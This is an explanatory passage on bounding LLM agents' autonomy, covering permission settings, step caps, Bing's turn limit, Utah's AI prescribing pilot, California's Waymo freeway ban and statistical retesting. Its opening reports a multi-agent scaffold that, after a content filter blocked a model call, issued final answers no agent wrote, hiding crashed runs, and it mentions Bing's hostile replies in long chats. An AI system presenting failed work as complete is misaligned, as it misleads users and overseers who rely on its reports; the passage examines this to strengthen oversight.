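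The scaffold also has to report failed runs as failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system and found that 26 had ended when a content filter blocked a call to the model. In 25 of those, the scaffold then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A billing manager who received such an answer would not know that the run had crashed.

### Limits in agent products

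Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex restrict autonomy mainly through permissions. Users can choose which commands run without approval and which files the agent may change. These settings limit the damage an agent can do, but a user who approves everything can still assign it a 40-hour task.

Many companies limit their agents to much shorter runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, which found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before intervention and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the work. A migration that needs 60 tool calls would require at least five interventions under a ten-step cap.

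Frequent approvals are weak protection if people stop reading what they approve. In one study, 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden faults because they ran generic checks. Little public data exists on how often users override an agent's limits, so a company should log every override and its result. It can also make limits harder to loosen than to tighten, as in one research system that narrows an agent's permissions automatically but requires approval to widen them.

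### Bing's cap on conversation length

Microsoft set an early limit on conversation length in February 2023, after its new Bing chatbot gave hostile and bizarre replies in long conversations. It allowed users five turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its answer. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model and that most users found their answer within five turns.

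The software ended each conversation at the cap, and users had to start a new one to continue. Microsoft set, enforced and relaxed the limit itself. Within days it raised the cap to six turns per conversation and 60 per day, and it later allowed longer conversations. Microsoft based the cap on a pattern of incidents and data on normal use, without measuring how success varied with conversation length. That evidence was enough for a temporary cap because most people lost little by it. To choose between caps of 15 and 30 turns, for example, Microsoft would have needed to test reliability at different lengths.

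### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah restricts what an AI prescriber can prescribe and requires physicians to review its decisions. In October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to issue first prescriptions for acne from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

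The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and the company sets the legal limit. It relaxes certain rules for 12 months from the launch, and only for the service in the approved proposal. A longer term would require an extension, and the exemption would not cover a drug outside the proposal. The state's licensing division, which enforces the rules for medical professions, is a party to the agreement.

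The evidence for loosening the review comes from the pilot. If physicians found no serious errors in the first 100 patients, they could be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors was below about 3%. After 500 patients with no serious errors, the bound would be 0.6%. A company that copies this design for its billing agent should set a maximum error rate for each stage as well as a number of jobs. Otherwise the agent could move to lighter review after 100 migrations even if engineers had corrected 20 of them.

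### California's freeway order

A regulator can narrow a limit after deployment. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure, and that a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles. The DMV called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety. The entries had continued despite an earlier restriction and the fixes that followed similar incidents in May.

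The California DMV's order barring Waymo from freeways applies to its permits for both public service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. The California halt was the state's second in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The restriction will remain until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that the company will continue freeway tests with trained specialists in the meantime. These tests should help it gather the evidence.

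The DMV excluded all freeways, although the incidents involved construction zones and police traffic control. A narrower ban would have relied on the cars to recognise those situations, which they had failed to do. The same approach is useful for agents. If a billing agent often misses refunds in two currencies, the company should exclude every database that contains a second currency code, because a program can check for that without relying on the agent.

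Such events are also foreseeable. Hawkins includes police traffic stops among the rare situations that an ODD description should cover, and recommends using operating experience to add detail where needed.

### Retesting after a change

The simplest safeguard against an outdated limit is to have the scaffold compare the model version, tools and settings with those on the card and pause delegation if anything differs. This also catches changes the developer makes without telling customers, provided the model's version label changes too.

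After a small update, a company could retest the agent on a reserved set of 60 varied migrations, allowing up to three failures, instead of repeating all 300 on the Exemplar Coder card. An agent that still succeeds 97% of the time would pass this shorter test in 89% of cases, while one that had dropped to 90% would pass in only 14%. The shorter test is enough to decide whether to keep using the agent under closer review, but renewing the claim of at least 95% success would still require the full test.

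The tests can also drift. *Task-to-Model Optimization for Enterprise LLM Coding Assistants* (2026) recommends recalibrating difficulty ratings every quarter and whenever the AI model that assigns them changes. Before relying on that model, a company should have people rate at least 300 past sessions and check that its ratings largely match theirs. Otherwise, a new model could rate the same jobs as easier, which would extend the limit by mistake.

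Results from ordinary work can reveal a problem between tests. Suppose a company suspends an agent after four or more failures in a batch of 20 jobs. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time would trigger the rule in only 1.6% of batches. If its success rate fell to 85%, it would trigger the rule in 35% of batches, so the company would have about a 73% chance of catching the drop within three batches. The rule works only if someone checks the results carefully enough to find the failures.

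### The cost of a limit that is too tight

An outdated limit can also be too strict. If METR's 50% horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about threefold in six months, so an old card could exclude a lot of work that a new model does well. The gain may be smaller at high success rates, since OpenAI's 80% horizon hardly changed while its 50% horizon more than doubled. The company therefore has to measure the new limit rather than scale up the old one.

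Screening has a price as well. Suppose 80 of a company's 100 jobs fall inside the envelope, where the agent succeeds 95% of the time, and it succeeds on 40% of the other 20. A screening check turns away 16 of the unsuitable jobs and, by mistake, 8 of the suitable ones:

| | Jobs given to the agent | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 100 | 84 | 16 | 84% |
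| With screening | 76 | 70 | 6 | 92% |

The check prevents 10 failures but also 14 successes. It is worthwhile only if a failure does more than 1.4 times as much harm as a success does good. A wrong refund that goes unnoticed for months probably does that much harm, but a bad draft that an engineer rejects in five minutes may not.

The right limit depends on how the company checks the agent's work. An agent that succeeds on only 56% of eight-hour jobs still saves time if a one-hour review reliably catches its failures, even though a limit based on 95% reliability would rule out those jobs. A company could set one limit for unsupervised work and a much longer one for work that an engineer reviews.

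People are also more likely to work around limits that seem pointless. An employee might split a ten-hour migration into three parts to get under a four-hour limit, without adding the checks that make splitting safe. Others may use an agent the company hasn't tested.

A strict limit can also prevent the company from learning that the limit should be longer, because the agent never attempts the excluded jobs. The company can run some jobs just beyond the limit on a copy of the database and have an engineer review every result. If the agent completes 59 different six-hour migrations without a failure, the company has reasonable grounds to extend its limit at 95% reliability from four hours to six for jobs of that kind.
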